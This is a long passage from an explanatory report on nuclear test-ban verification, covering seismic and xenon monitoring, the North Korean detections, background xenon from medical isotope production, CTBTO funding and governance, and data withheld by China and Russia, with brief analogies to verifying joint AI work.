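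In June 1990 the two governments signed new protocols for verifying the 1974 treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions. The protocols permitted both CORRTEX and seismic measurements and gave them equal weight. For large tests, the United States could use three designated stations in the Soviet Union, at Arti, Obninsk and Novosibirsk. The Arti and Obninsk stations originated in NRDC's second agreement with the Academy of Sciences, so a private research project had helped supply equipment for a treaty. Cochran noted that the whole research network cost less to set up and run for a year than a single CORRTEX measurement in the Soviet Union.

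### Better readings and changed minds

Seismologists learned less from these experiments than the publicity might suggest. Participants told Amramina and Pilipenko that specialists on both sides already knew most of the results, including the difference between the two test sites. In January 1987, Sykes had argued in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* that recalculated yields pointed to Soviet compliance. The practical gains were known yields, recordings from inside the Soviet Union and new Soviet instruments. The experiments also demonstrated these results to politicians, who could no longer choose so easily between competing experts.

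The improved readings were good evidence against the charge of cheating, because they showed that Soviet tests had probably stayed within the limit. They could not show why the Soviet government was complying or what it would do next.

Moscow's willingness to admit American scientists revealed more about its intentions, and it supports the idea that joint work builds trust. The Soviet government let foreigners work in the Semipalatinsk region, which it had long kept closed, and later disclosed the yields of past tests. But Gorbachev had already stopped testing and wanted Reagan to follow, so the access was a result of Soviet policy more than a cause of it. The requirement to switch off the instruments also shows how much the military still wanted to hide.

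The American government was slow to change its judgement. In June 1988 the head of its arms control agency still called Soviet violations likely, partly citing the lack of certainty that the Soviet Union was complying. In February 1990 the administration said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. This weaker claim came a year and a half after the joint experiment and nearly thirteen years after the Air Force's own reviewers had accepted that the formula was wrong.

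Soviet officials had reason to doubt that the United States wanted to stop testing. If the Reagan administration had wanted a ban and doubted only the instruments, it would probably have welcomed stations near Semipalatinsk. Instead, it obstructed the matching stations in Nevada and promoted a method that could not help verify a complete ban. Joint experiments can reveal a disagreement about goals, but better instruments will not resolve it.

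### The laboratory exchanges and the Cox Report

In the 1990s the United States arranged exchanges between its nuclear weapons laboratories and those of Russia and China. The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange with Russia ran from 1994 to 2005, and a similar arms control exchange with China ran from 1994 to 1999. Scientists worked on ways to store and monitor nuclear material, prevent accidents and theft, and verify disarmament. They agreed on security rules in advance and tried to share procedures and general techniques without revealing weapon designs.

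These exchanges had an advantage over the argument about Soviet yields, because every participant wanted to stop terrorists or criminals from getting nuclear material. A Chinese laboratory could adopt a better method of accounting for its plutonium without settling any dispute with Washington about the size of China's arsenal. Such cooperation is therefore easier to begin, but it is also weaker evidence of trust, since governments that fear each other can still work together against theft.

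The laboratories were also riskier places to meet than a seismic station. Engineers know in advance what a seismometer will record, but nobody can list everything a weapons scientist might learn from a week of conversation or from seeing which questions the hosts avoid. Joint AI trials inside laboratories would have the same problem.

In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing design information on advanced American nuclear warheads. A spy scandal at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories in the exchange, was already in the news. The laboratory had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist whom investigators suspected of spying for China. Lee later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information, but prosecutors never charged him with passing any to China.

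The uproar ended the exchange with China, while the Russian one continued for another six years. The two programmes had similar subjects and precautions, so American politics probably explains most of the difference. The United States also had a pressing reason to keep working with Russia, where the Soviet collapse had left large stocks of nuclear material poorly guarded. It had no comparable emergency in China to weigh against the fear of espionage. Suspicion of the laboratories as a whole was enough to end the Chinese programme, without proof that it had leaked a secret.

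## How airborne radioactivity is measured and traced

Seismic waves cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear, so analysts also need radioactive material from the explosion. When uranium or plutonium atoms split, a process called fission, they leave lighter radioactive atoms called fission products, which chemical explosives do not produce.

The IMS has 80 planned stations that sample the air. According to CTBTO (2013), air sampling is the only one of the network's four technologies that can provide clear evidence that an explosion was nuclear. The stations take longer than seismometers to detect an explosion because the wind has to carry radioactive material to them. Nuclear reactors also release some of the same substances.

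### From wartime spying to fallout maps

Radioactivity monitoring began as espionage. In late 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, asked the physicist Luis Alvarez for a way to detect German nuclear work from a distance. Alvarez chose to look for xenon-133, a radioactive gas that reactors release. In the autumn of 1944 aircraft carrying detectors found no sign of an advanced German programme. After the war the United States built a secret monitoring network, which together with a British one detected the first Soviet nuclear test, held in August 1949, as the historian Nestor Herran recounts in *From military surveillance to citizen counter-expertise*.

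Fallout, the radioactive debris from a nuclear explosion, came to public attention in March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands spread it over nearby atolls and a Japanese fishing boat. A Japanese campaign against nuclear weapons gathered more than 35 million signatures, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. In December 1955 the UN General Assembly created the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), whose 15 member states included the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain.

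UNSCEAR's first report, in 1958, contained the first world map of strontium-90 from fallout. Strontium-90 is a fission product that the body absorbs into bone because it resembles calcium. In an anniversary article, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) credits this report and another in 1962 with laying the scientific groundwork for the 1963 treaty that banned atmospheric nuclear tests. An anniversary tribute is weak evidence that the reports changed any government's mind, but the reports did give rival governments a common set of figures.

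Herran argues that health monitoring also helped governments manage public opinion. The strontium map used data from 350 stations, most of them part of existing American infrastructure. Some European stations that measured fallout also belonged to the Anglo-American network for detecting Soviet tests, but a map of health risks could be published without mentioning that surveillance. In *From unscare to UNSCEAR*, Herran (2013) describes diplomatic strategies and intelligence techniques for controlling the committee's scientific debate and public image.

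Thorleif Hvinden, a Norwegian defence researcher who surveyed Europe's monitoring stations in 1958 and 1959, provides the best evidence that officials wanted to calm people. His reasons for routine measurement included protecting people from contamination, settling compensation claims and being able "to allay unreasoned apprehensions". But measurements could also increase public concern. Public anxiety led the American government to declassify its strontium data in 1956, and a citizens' group in St Louis began its own survey of strontium-90 in children's teeth.

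The IAEA deliberately combined health services with weapons controls. Gunnar Randers, a Norwegian physicist, advised the agency's director that states would see international control only as an inconvenience unless it was combined with services they wanted. *Sharing the "Safe" Atom?*, by Creager and Rentetzi, describes how the agency offered help with radiation safety, but its scientific advisers soon worried that it was neglecting its duty to stop states from diverting nuclear material to weapons. The first inspection system, which the board approved in January 1961, no longer included health and safety. The agency did not consolidate its authority over inspections until after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States had accepted help with safety without accepting control, which is a problem for the idea that a useful civilian system will make monitoring welcome.

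### What happens at a station

A station's basic equipment draws air through a large filter for about a day. Most fission products attach to dust (Oleson, 2015, *Beyond the bomb*), so the filter catches them. The filter then sits for up to a day while short-lived natural radioactivity, mostly from radon gas, decays. After that, it spends about another day beside a detector.

The detector measures the energy of each gamma ray, a kind of high-energy light that many radioactive atoms emit. A gamma spectrum is a graph of the number of rays at each energy. Each radioactive substance produces peaks at its own energies, and the size of a peak shows how much of the substance is present. Caesium-137, for example, has a peak at 662 thousand electronvolts. Software analyses the spectrum, then a specialist reviews it. The system's laboratories measure some samples again as a check.

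One peak is rarely enough to identify a test. Stations have recorded jumps in caesium-137 when forest fires burned trees that had absorbed it after the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986. A mixture that includes short-lived products such as barium-140, with a half-life of about 13 days, is much more suspicious because old fallout no longer contains them. (A half-life is the time in which half of a radioactive substance decays.)

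Filters work well for explosions in the open air, but almost no dust escapes from a well-contained underground test. Xenon is more likely to escape because it is a noble gas, which hardly reacts with anything. It can seep through cracks in the rock, and rain does not wash it out of the air. It also passes through filters, so some stations have a separate system that traps xenon from the air, purifies it and measures its radioactivity. Many of these systems count a decay only when they detect an electron and a gamma ray or X-ray at almost the same time, which removes most stray signals.

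Analysts look for four isotopes, or versions, of xenon. Their half-lives are 9.1 hours for xenon-135, 2.19 days for xenon-133m, 5.24 days for xenon-133 and 11.9 days for xenon-131m. The letter m marks a nucleus with extra energy that it later releases.

Scientists measure radioactivity in becquerels, or decays per second. The amounts of radioactive xenon in air are so small that they are measured in thousandths of a becquerel per cubic metre (mBq/m³). At 1 mBq/m³, a cubic metre of air contains only about 650 atoms of xenon-133, and one decays about every 17 minutes.

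The xenon network is less complete than the filter network. At the end of 2025, 73 of the 80 planned filter stations were certified, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Of the 40 planned xenon systems, 32 were in place and 26 were certified. Only five of the 16 laboratories were certified for xenon. Host countries can also interrupt the flow of data, as Russia did at some stations in 2019.

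### Tracing air back to its source

A xenon reading shows what was in the air at the station, but not where it came from. To trace the source, analysts use atmospheric transport modelling, which calculates how the wind carries material. In a computer model, they release many imaginary particles at the station and run recorded weather backwards. Places near the ground that many particles pass through are possible sources. For each place and hour, the model gives a sensitivity, the share of material released there at that time that would have ended up in the sample.

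In *Atmospheric transport modelling analyzing source regions for recurring peak detections of radioxenon*, Ross, Hupe and Brander used this method on recent readings from Takasaki, Japan. Two of them are from Germany's geological institute and one is from its radiation protection office. They followed 360,000 particles per run for 144 hours. They divided the map into quarter-degree squares, about 28 km from north to south, and counted the particles in the lowest 500 metres of air.

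A single sample usually leaves a long strip of possible source locations. If the xenon in several samples came from the same place under different winds, the strips should cross there. Samples without xenon also help, because they rule out places from which the wind would have carried it to the station. But a sample collected over 12 or 24 hours mixes air from different directions, so shorter sampling would locate the source more precisely. One system in Ottawa has already collected samples over 12 and 8 hours.

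### North Korea's test of February 2013

Seismic stations recorded North Korea's third nuclear test on 12 February 2013 within minutes. For the next three weeks, radionuclide stations in Japan and around North Korea found no significant trace of it, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's summary, *Detection of radionuclides from the third nuclear test ban by North Korea*. On 8 and 9 April, the station at Takasaki, about 1,000 km from the test site, detected xenon-133 and xenon-131m together at concentrations above the normal range. A station at Ussuriysk in Russia found lower levels a few days later.

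By 8 April, 55 days had passed. The share of an isotope that remains after a time t is

share left = (1/2)^(t/T)

where T is its half-life. For xenon-133, 55 days is about 10.5 half-lives, so only 0.07% of the original amount was left.

| Isotope | Half-lives in 55 days | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| Xenon-135 | 145 | effectively none |
| Xenon-133m | 25 | 1 in 36 million |
| Xenon-133 | 10.5 | 1 in 1,400 |
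| Xenon-131m | 4.6 | 1 in 25 |

These shares explain why the stations found only the two longer-lived isotopes and how analysts could date the explosion. Xenon-133 decays faster than xenon-131m, so without any new supply, the ratio of xenon-131m to xenon-133 doubles about every 9.4 days. An error of 50% in the ratio would move the estimated date by only five or six days.

Radioactive iodine from the explosion keeps decaying into xenon for weeks, so analysts compare the measured ratio with a model of the whole decay process. The CTBTO concluded that the xenon came from fission more than 50 days before the detection, which fits the date of the test.

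The ratio gives only the date of the fission, so analysts used the winds to estimate when the gas escaped. In *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System*, Ringbom, Axelsson and colleagues (2014) concluded that the xenon probably left the test site about seven weeks after the explosion, and that a single release could not explain all the readings. Each release contained roughly 1–10% of the xenon that a 10-kiloton explosion would produce. The ratios could not show whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium.

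Such a long delay is plausible. *Detection of nuclear testing from surface concentration measurements* (Kurzeja, Buckley and colleagues, 2017) describes three ways gas can escape from an underground test. Pressure in the cavity can force it out within hours, heat can drive it upwards for days or weeks, and changes in air pressure can draw it through cracks for months. The paper's analysis of the Ussuriysk data suggests that the site leaked continuously in April and that the station recorded xenon only when the wind carried the gas there. This differs from the account of a few separate releases, but in both accounts the gas came from the test site.

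The evidence was strong because the xenon's age matched the test, the winds could have carried it from the test site, and neither station had recorded anything similar before. But it was not conclusive on its own. Mika Nikkinen, a CTBTO expert, said at the time that a reactor could have produced the same xenon under certain conditions, although the organisation knew of no such release. Later modelling with 51 versions of the weather confirmed the test site as a likely source but did not rule out a less certain one near the China-Mongolia border.

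Analysts also knew from the seismic data where and when to look. Kurzeja and colleagues note that this kind of analysis relies on a notification or other sign that a test has taken place. Xenon detected seven weeks after an unknown event would have been much harder to explain.

### Tests with little or no xenon

The network detected no xenon from North Korea's 2009 test, although the 2006 test had left traces and was only about a third as large by seismic estimates. The amount of gas that escapes depends on the depth of the explosion, the rock and the testers' care. Only about half of Soviet underground tests released measurable amounts of noble gas, according to figures that Kurzeja and colleagues cite. A state that seals its tunnels well therefore has a fair chance of leaving no radioactive evidence, so a clean air sample cannot rule out a test.

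After North Korea's nuclear test in January 2016, the Takasaki station detected xenon-133, and the winds were consistent with a North Korean source. But the level was typical for the station, and Ross and colleagues found that similar peaks in 2015 had come from the direction of Japanese sites. Without a second isotope, analysts also could not date the fission.

In May 2010, four stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected xenon and its decay products in air that had crossed North Korea a few days earlier, but no seismic station had detected a nuclear test. In *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010*, the Swedish defence researcher De Geer argued that the readings were consistent with a small test on 11 May. Wright (2013) examined the claim using wind models and xenon calculations in *Low-Yield Nuclear Testing by North Korea in May 2010*.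 However, consistency with a test is a weak standard when there is no seismic event to match.

### Medical isotopes and other civilian xenon

Medical isotope production is the largest source of radioactive xenon in the world's air. Hospitals use the isotope technetium-99m to image the inside of the body. To supply it, producers usually put uranium targets in a reactor for five to seven days and then dissolve them, which releases xenon.

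Xenon from medical isotope production can resemble a bomb's because the uranium spends less than a week in a reactor, so the mixture is still close to that from fresh fission. Fuel in a power reactor stays there for more than a year, which gives longer-lived xenon-131m time to build up relative to the short-lived isotopes. Early xenon monitoring used isotope ratios to distinguish explosions from reactors, but IMS measurements later showed that some medical isotope plants emit xenon with ratios indistinguishable from an explosion's, according to *Will 37Ar emissions from light water power reactors become an obstacle* (2020).

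Switching to another gas may not solve the problem. Planners want on-site inspectors to measure argon-37, which forms when neutrons from an explosion strike calcium in the rock. But power reactors also emit argon-37, and nuclear facilities do not monitor how much of it they release.

The most direct remedy is for producers to report what leaves their chimneys. Two of the largest, the Chalk River laboratories in Canada and the Institute for Radioelements in Belgium, gave their emissions data to Hoffman and Berg of Canada's health department. Chalk River's monitor recorded emissions every half hour. In *Medical isotope production, research reactors and their contribution*, Hoffman and Berg (2018) compared the data with IMS readings from periods when Chalk River was operating normally, was completely shut down, or was running its reactor without making isotopes.

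North American stations typically recorded more xenon while Chalk River was producing. When it shut down, xenon-133 rose at European stations, probably because the Belgian plant was making up the shortfall. After Chalk River stopped making isotopes in 2016, the typical level across all the stations barely changed. The reactor kept running and was a significant source, even though it accounted for only 1–5% of the site's emissions. Many readings in Ottawa from this period still fell on the explosion side of the line analysts use to screen xenon ratios. Hoffman and Berg concluded that using ratios alone near such reactors would produce many false alarms.

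When they wrote, the Canadian data were about to become available to the CTBTO on request. With such records, an analyst can calculate how much xenon a plant should have added to a sample and check whether the sample contains more than that. But the method depends on the plant's operators being honest and willing to share its working schedule.

Some producers have also pledged to reduce their emissions. One simple way is to store the gas for 30 days before releasing it, which would cut the xenon-133 to about 2% of its original amount. Storage would also remove almost all of the two shortest-lived isotopes, so the remaining gas would look less like the product of a recent explosion. But Hoffman and Berg expect research reactors to matter more as isotope plants become cleaner, so cuts by medical producers would not end the problem.

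To measure background xenon more closely, the CTBTO runs three movable systems in Japan, at Horonobe, Mutsu and Fukuoka, with money from the European Union and Japan. JAEA reports that xenon-133 turned up frequently at Horonobe and Mutsu, as well as at Takasaki. A station that often records xenon needs a long history of readings before anyone can call one unusual.

### A new source near Yongbyon

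Even a long history of measurements can become out of date. From January 2024 to August 2025, Takasaki collected 115 samples with more than 8 mBq/m³ of xenon-133, compared with a peak of about 1 mBq/m³ after the January 2016 test. The highest reached 80 mBq/m³, and some samples contained all four isotopes, according to CTBTO staff in *Investigating unusual high-level radioxenon detection episodes at several locations* (Bare, Mlwilo and colleagues, 2025). These levels are still far too low to harm anyone.

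Ross and colleagues traced the samples to the area around Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, and ruled out the nuclear test site as their common origin. They suggested that the source was a new light-water reactor, which had reportedly been operating since October 2023. But analysts of satellite images reported in 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) that this reactor was still being tested before its first nuclear fuel was loaded. If the analysts are right, the xenon must have come from something else, perhaps the older reactor at the same complex. A summary of the poster by Ross and Hupe also allows that sources near the station may have contributed. Ross, Brander and Hupe called the attribution to the Yongbyon area clear in *Coincidence source localization by backward atmospheric transport modelling* (2026).

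Researchers are now studying how far xenon from Yongbyon could hide traces of a nuclear test. The monitoring station at Takasaki, Japan, matters most for North Korea in winter, when it is downwind of the Korean peninsula. A release like the one in January 2016 could easily disappear among the new xenon peaks, whether or not North Korea intends them to hide anything. Canada and Belgium could ask their medical isotope producers for data on chimney emissions, but North Korea can't be expected to provide the same for Yongbyon, so the cooperation that makes civilian xenon easier to recognise is missing where a test is most likely.

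### Fukushima

The March 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear power plant led to an unplanned civilian use of the network. IMS stations detected radioactive particles and gases from the damaged reactors and tracked them around the world. Governments and the World Health Organization used the data in their relief efforts, according to NTI's *Verification and Monitoring* (2023). Scientists outside the network also tracked the release. *Detection of 133Xe from the Fukushima nuclear power plant* (2013) reports that a research flight found xenon-133 from the plant high above Germany.

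Monitoring an accident is easier than finding a secret test because the source of the radioactivity is known. Analysts can forecast where the wind will carry it and use readings along the way to correct the forecast. This gave governments without such stations of their own a practical benefit from membership, even if no one broke the treaty.

The accident also interfered with the network's original purpose of detecting nuclear tests. So much xenon entered the air that Hoffman and Berg later excluded all readings between 11 March and 31 August 2011 from their study of the normal background. A small leak from an underground test during the worst of those months could have gone unrecognised.

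## Who controls the stations, the data and the budget

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, host countries own and operate the monitoring stations that tracked Fukushima's radioactivity around the world. The CTBTO sets technical standards, pays much of the cost and collects the data. Because the treaty is not in force, hosts send their data voluntarily and can stop at any time.

### From a station to a government

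The IMS's planned stations and laboratories are in 89 countries. A host normally signs an agreement that exempts the CTBTO from taxes and customs duties and sets terms for maintaining and upgrading the station. Without one in force, replacement parts can more easily be held up at customs. According to the CTBTO, 50 hosts had signed agreements by the end of 2025, and 42 of those were in force.

The CTBTO certifies that a station meets the network's technical and performance requirements before the station counts as operational. It checks the station again after any major change, such as new equipment.

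The stations send their data to Vienna through a closed network of satellite, internet and land links. Eight countries manage their own part of this network. Readings from two Chinese seismic stations, Hailar and Lanzhou, pass through China's national data centre in Beijing before they reach Vienna (CTBTO, 2017). Equipment at each station adds a digital signature that no longer matches if someone alters the data later. The signature can't reveal interference with the instrument itself, and it doesn't help if the data never arrive.

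All 187 states that have signed the treaty can access the raw data and bulletins, and they judge for themselves whether anyone has broken it. This leaves accusations to governments, which have to deal with the consequences. But a government without trained analysts has to rely on another country's reading of the same data. Since 2022, a CTBTO programme has helped 17 states set up or revive a national data centre and supplied equipment to 19.

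Governments also oversee the methods. In 2025 a working group of member states approved NET-VISA, the program that groups signals into events, as the new starting point for the analysts' daily review. Such approval takes time, but it makes it harder for a state to claim later that the organization in Vienna changed the software to incriminate it.

### Coverage and money

By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had certified 293 of the 321 planned stations. Work on 13 had not started. The table combines those counts with the average share of data that certified stations delivered in 2024.

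| Type of station | Planned | Certified | Not started | Data delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 3 | 87.8% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 3 | 84.1% |
| Underwater sound | 11 | 11 | 0 | 84.5% |
| Low-pitched sound in air | 60 | 54 | 4 | 97.5% |
| Radionuclide (filters) | 80 | 73 | 3 | 95.5% |

The whole network carries about 36 gigabytes a day, less than many phones can store. About an eighth of the data from primary seismic stations is missing, often for ordinary reasons such as power cuts, repairs and old equipment.

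Host countries have to pay for the upkeep of auxiliary seismic stations, because the CTBTO covers only the cost of authenticating and transmitting their data. Poorer countries often struggle to pay, and it can be hard for the CTBTO to tell whether a station has run out of money or been switched off by its government. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have helped. Two Indonesian stations resumed work in 2025, and stations in Bangladesh, Senegal and Sri Lanka needed attention to keep them stable.

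The CTBTO's budget for 2025 was $81.5 million plus €57.8 million, which it counts as $139.3 million by treating each euro as a dollar. Member states froze that total for 2026, so inflation will reduce what it buys. The organisation has had about $3.15 billion available since 1997 and has spent around 80% of it on verification.

Member states also paid more slowly in 2025. By the end of the year they had paid about 84% of what they owed for 2025, compared with 93–95% a year earlier, and only 104 states had paid in full. If the contributions due added up to the whole budget, member states still owed about $13 million and €9.5 million for the year. The United States pays about a fifth of the organisation's operating costs, so one large contributor paying late could explain most of the drop.

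The shortfall comes as many stations are wearing out. In 2025 the CTBTO worked on 62 projects to replace or renovate ageing equipment at certified stations. Governments gave up $12.4 million of the $26.1 million surplus they were entitled to from 2022–23, including $9.9 million for maintaining the network. A member state that wanted to weaken the IMS could stay in the treaty, vote for frozen budgets and pay late.

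### Civilian access and the 2004 tsunami

On 26 December 2004 an earthquake off Sumatra caused a tsunami that killed more than 200,000 people around the Indian Ocean. IMS stations recorded the earthquake, but the CTBTO shared the data only with member states and had no arrangement to send it directly to tsunami warning centres. Faster data alone would probably have saved few people, because the Indian Ocean had no tsunami warning system to pass an alert to the coasts.

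The treaty says that it does not restrict the exchange of data for science. Some member states were still wary of wider access, partly because they had created the organisation to verify a test ban. They also had political reasons for caution, since a university or campaign group with the raw recordings could announce a suspected test before any government had examined the evidence, and recordings made in a country hosting a station might be used against it.

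After the tsunami, member states let the CTBTO send data to warning centres, on a trial basis in 2005 and under a permanent policy from 2006. Russia signed an agreement in 2013, and in 2025 Cuba and Peru became the 21st and 22nd countries to sign one. Warning centres use the data to locate an earthquake and judge whether it is likely to cause a tsunami, as Xyoli Pérez Campos, who runs the IMS for the CTBTO, explained in the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* (2025).

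Researchers have less access. They can get specific data free of charge under a contract, and have used IMS data to track whale migrations and study the 2022 eruption in Tonga. But at the end of 2025 there were only 28 active contracts, covering 60 users in 13 countries. By contrast, anyone could buy copies of records from the American seismograph network in the 1960s.

Governments probably found it easier to agree on tsunami warnings because a warning centre needs data on large earthquakes, while disputes over secret tests are about tiny events. The US military makes a similar distinction in its own monitoring network. *Defense Nuclear Monitoring System Helps in Disasters* (Pellerin, 2011) reported that the network alerts the US Geological Survey to earthquakes above about magnitude 6. The network's chief scientist would not disclose the smallest event it could detect.

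### The gap in China's data

China agreed to host 11 IMS stations, but none sent data to Vienna until January 2014, more than 17 years after China signed the treaty. The CTBTO's *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data* (2014) links the change to a visit by the organisation's new head, Lassina Zerbo, and to training for Chinese station managers. By the end of 2017 the CTBTO had certified five of the stations.

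Then the certified stations stopped sending data for more than a year. In its annual report on arms control compliance, the State Department (2020) accused China of "frequently blocking the flow of data" and listed this among its reasons for suspecting secret tests. But it conceded that there were "other, more plausible explanations" for the missing data.

A CTBTO spokeswoman said that the stations stopped transmitting in 2018, once testing and certification were complete, and resumed in August 2019, when the organisation and the Chinese operators finished negotiating contracts for running them. *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (Kimball, 2020) describes the interruption as part of the normal certification process. China's foreign ministry responded to the American charges by pointing to China's support for the treaty and contributions to the CTBTO, and warned that the United States might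 itself resume nuclear testing.

The CTBTO's account is more convincing. All five stations stopped and restarted around the same two steps in the contract process, and China would hardly have needed to shut them down for more than a year to hide a single test. The spokeswoman also said there had been virtually no interruption since September 2019, according to Fox Business' *Possible Chinese nuclear testing stirs US concern*. A later American compliance report dropped the charge, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

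Still, the Chinese stations had sent data during the testing phase, so they could evidently do so without these contracts. The dispute over terms deprived the network of data from five stations for over a year, the same loss a deliberate cover-up would have caused.

### Russia's silent stations

On 8 August 2019 an explosion during a rocket engine test near Nyonoksa, in the far north of Russia, killed five nuclear workers. Two days later the nearest IMS radionuclide stations, Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data. Two more, Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped on 13 August. A CTBTO simulation showed that any radioactive cloud would have reached Dubna on 10 August and Kirov on 11 August, according to The Fiji Times.

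Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". But Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that Russia sent radionuclide data voluntarily and that the accident was not the CTBTO's business, as The Moscow Times (2019) reported.

Several stations are unlikely to fail at once by chance. Arms Control Wonk's *the Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) raised this question soon after the accident, and the 2024 figures allow a rough estimate. If each station is silent 4.5% of the time and failures are unrelated, two particular stations will both be silent about one day in 500, and four particular stations about one day in 250,000.

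The stations went offline in two pairs, three days apart. A shared fault, for example in a national communications link, may have caused the failures, but it would more naturally have taken all the stations offline at once. Michael Schöppner, a scientist in Vienna who works closely with the CTBTO, told DW that the affected stations were the ones in the path of air from the accident area, which suggested that somebody had switched them off deliberately. Two stations farther east, Peledui and Bilibino, later came back online.

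Deliberate interference is a likelier explanation than a network fault, though no public evidence proves it. Ryabkov was right that Russia had no binding duty to send the data and that the accident was not a nuclear test, but a government whose network had really failed would have little reason to argue that it was free to withhold data. The CTBTO could do little except ask the operators for information and publicise the outage, as Zerbo did on Twitter, where he also shared the simulation.

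### Stations that nobody has built

A government can leave a gap by interrupting data from existing stations, as China and Russia did, or by never allowing a station. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2014* (2015) lists four planned stations with no country or location, only the words "details to be determined". They are a primary seismic, an auxiliary seismic, an infrasound and a radionuclide station.

The stations are numbered alphabetically by country. The missing radionuclide station comes straight after Iceland's, and the missing auxiliary station comes straight before Indonesia's first, which suggests that both were meant for India. India rejected the treaty in 1996, objecting that the nuclear powers could keep their arsenals without a deadline for disarmament.

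Those four account for less than a third of the stations on which work has not started. The CTBTO credits political agreements for recent progress in several countries where little had happened before, so the obstacles there were probably political too.

### The accusation about June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China was hiding its tests by setting them off in large underground cavities, which weaken the seismic signal. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the test ban treaty. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless and said Washington was inventing an excuse to resume its own tests.

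The same day, the CTBTO said that it had not detected any event that looked like a nuclear test at that time, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this conclusion. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, gave a time of 09:18 GMT and a magnitude of 2.75. The CTBTO then said that its network had detected two very small events at 09:18, 12 seconds apart, and that it could not determine their cause from its data alone.

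The two statements are consistent, because an event can register and still be too weak to identify. But the first was easy to misread as a finding that nothing had happened. Mentioning the tiny signals from the start would have made it clearer.

In the hard-rock formula with a slope of 1, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 20 tons of TNT packed tightly into rock. A cavity in rock can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, according to a National Academies estimate that Liang cites. With such a cavity, the real yield could have been 400 to 800 tons, which fits DiNanno's claim that China was preparing tests in the hundreds of tons. But if a cavity is assumed, almost any small tremor near a test site could be a substantial nuclear test.

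Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything but an explosion. The Norwegian institute NORSAR found that the P-waves were strong compared with the S-waves, as they would be in an explosion. But it had only a weak signal from the single station in Kazakhstan. Ben Dando, who heads its seismology and verification work, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that NORSAR could neither confirm nor deny a nuclear test.

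CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* also found nothing conclusive in satellite images for or against the charge. It found no event at the test site that day in several earthquake databases, only a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 km away.

That larger event is the only one from the region in the CTBTO's reviewed bulletin for 21 to 23 June 2020. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, compared the same network's recordings with the waveforms of past events. Events in nearly the same place produce similar waveforms, so this method can find signals too weak for the usual software. The search found 30 events over the three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred during the working day, which suggests mining and other industrial activity.

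An analyst would still have to confirm Kitov's events, and the paper does not discuss the 09:18 signals. But it shows that small events are common in the region and that the bulletin misses most of them. So a tiny signal there is weak evidence of a nuclear test, and the lack of a bulletin entry does little to rule one out.

Even an event that was clearly an explosion might not be nuclear. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reported that the United States set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September 2026 to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. Radioactive gas could distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one, but neither CTBTO statement mentions any.

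The network did better in October 2024, when it recorded another suspicious pair of events, two small tremors in northern Iran that seismologists confirmed were natural. For June 2020, a good recording from nearby would probably help more than further analysis of the one from Kazakhstan. A nearby recording from the Chinese station at Urumqi helped seismologists with the puzzling event of 2003.

The treaty provides for consultations and on-site inspections in such cases, but neither is available yet. In September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Washington and Beijing had been holding quiet talks on China's nuclear arsenal amid American doubts about China's compliance, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026).

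Informal contact between scientists has also become riskier. China has detained Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who has studied underground nuclear tests, since November 2024 on spying charges, according to Chen's supporters and a US senator quoted in *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026).

The shared data made the American claim easier to check. Within two days of Yeaw's talk, NORSAR published its own analysis of the signal. If the only recording had come from an American spy station, other governments would have had to accept the claim on trust or ignore it.

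### Why overlap matters more than promises

A neighbour's station that can record the same event is more valuable than a country's promise to keep sending data. Kazakhstan's station was useful because China did not control it. North Korea hosts no IMS stations, yet IMS stations in other countries detected all six of its nuclear tests.

Seismologists usually need three stations to locate an event, so overlapping coverage helps when some stations fail. According to Kitov, the completed network should have at least three primary stations within 20 degrees, or about 2,200 km, of any point on land. If each station delivers data 87.8% of the time and stations fail independently, all three will be working only 68% of the time. With four stations in range, at least three will be working 92% of the time, and with five, 98.5%.

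A government can switch off all its own stations at once, so a second station in the same country adds little protection against this. The number of different host governments within range is therefore a better guide than the number of stations to how well a network would survive a political dispute.

Overlap works best for large seismic events, which many countries can record. It works less well for airborne radioactivity, because which stations can detect it depends on the wind. According to one model, the cloud from Nyonoksa would have stayed almost entirely over Russia, so foreign stations could not have replaced the Russian ones that had stopped sending data. Overlap is also limited for small seismic events, which only nearby stations record. If Kazakhstan had withheld its data for June 2020, outsiders would have had almost nothing to check the American accusation against. Instruments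 inside a data centre would have no neighbouring stations to provide a check.

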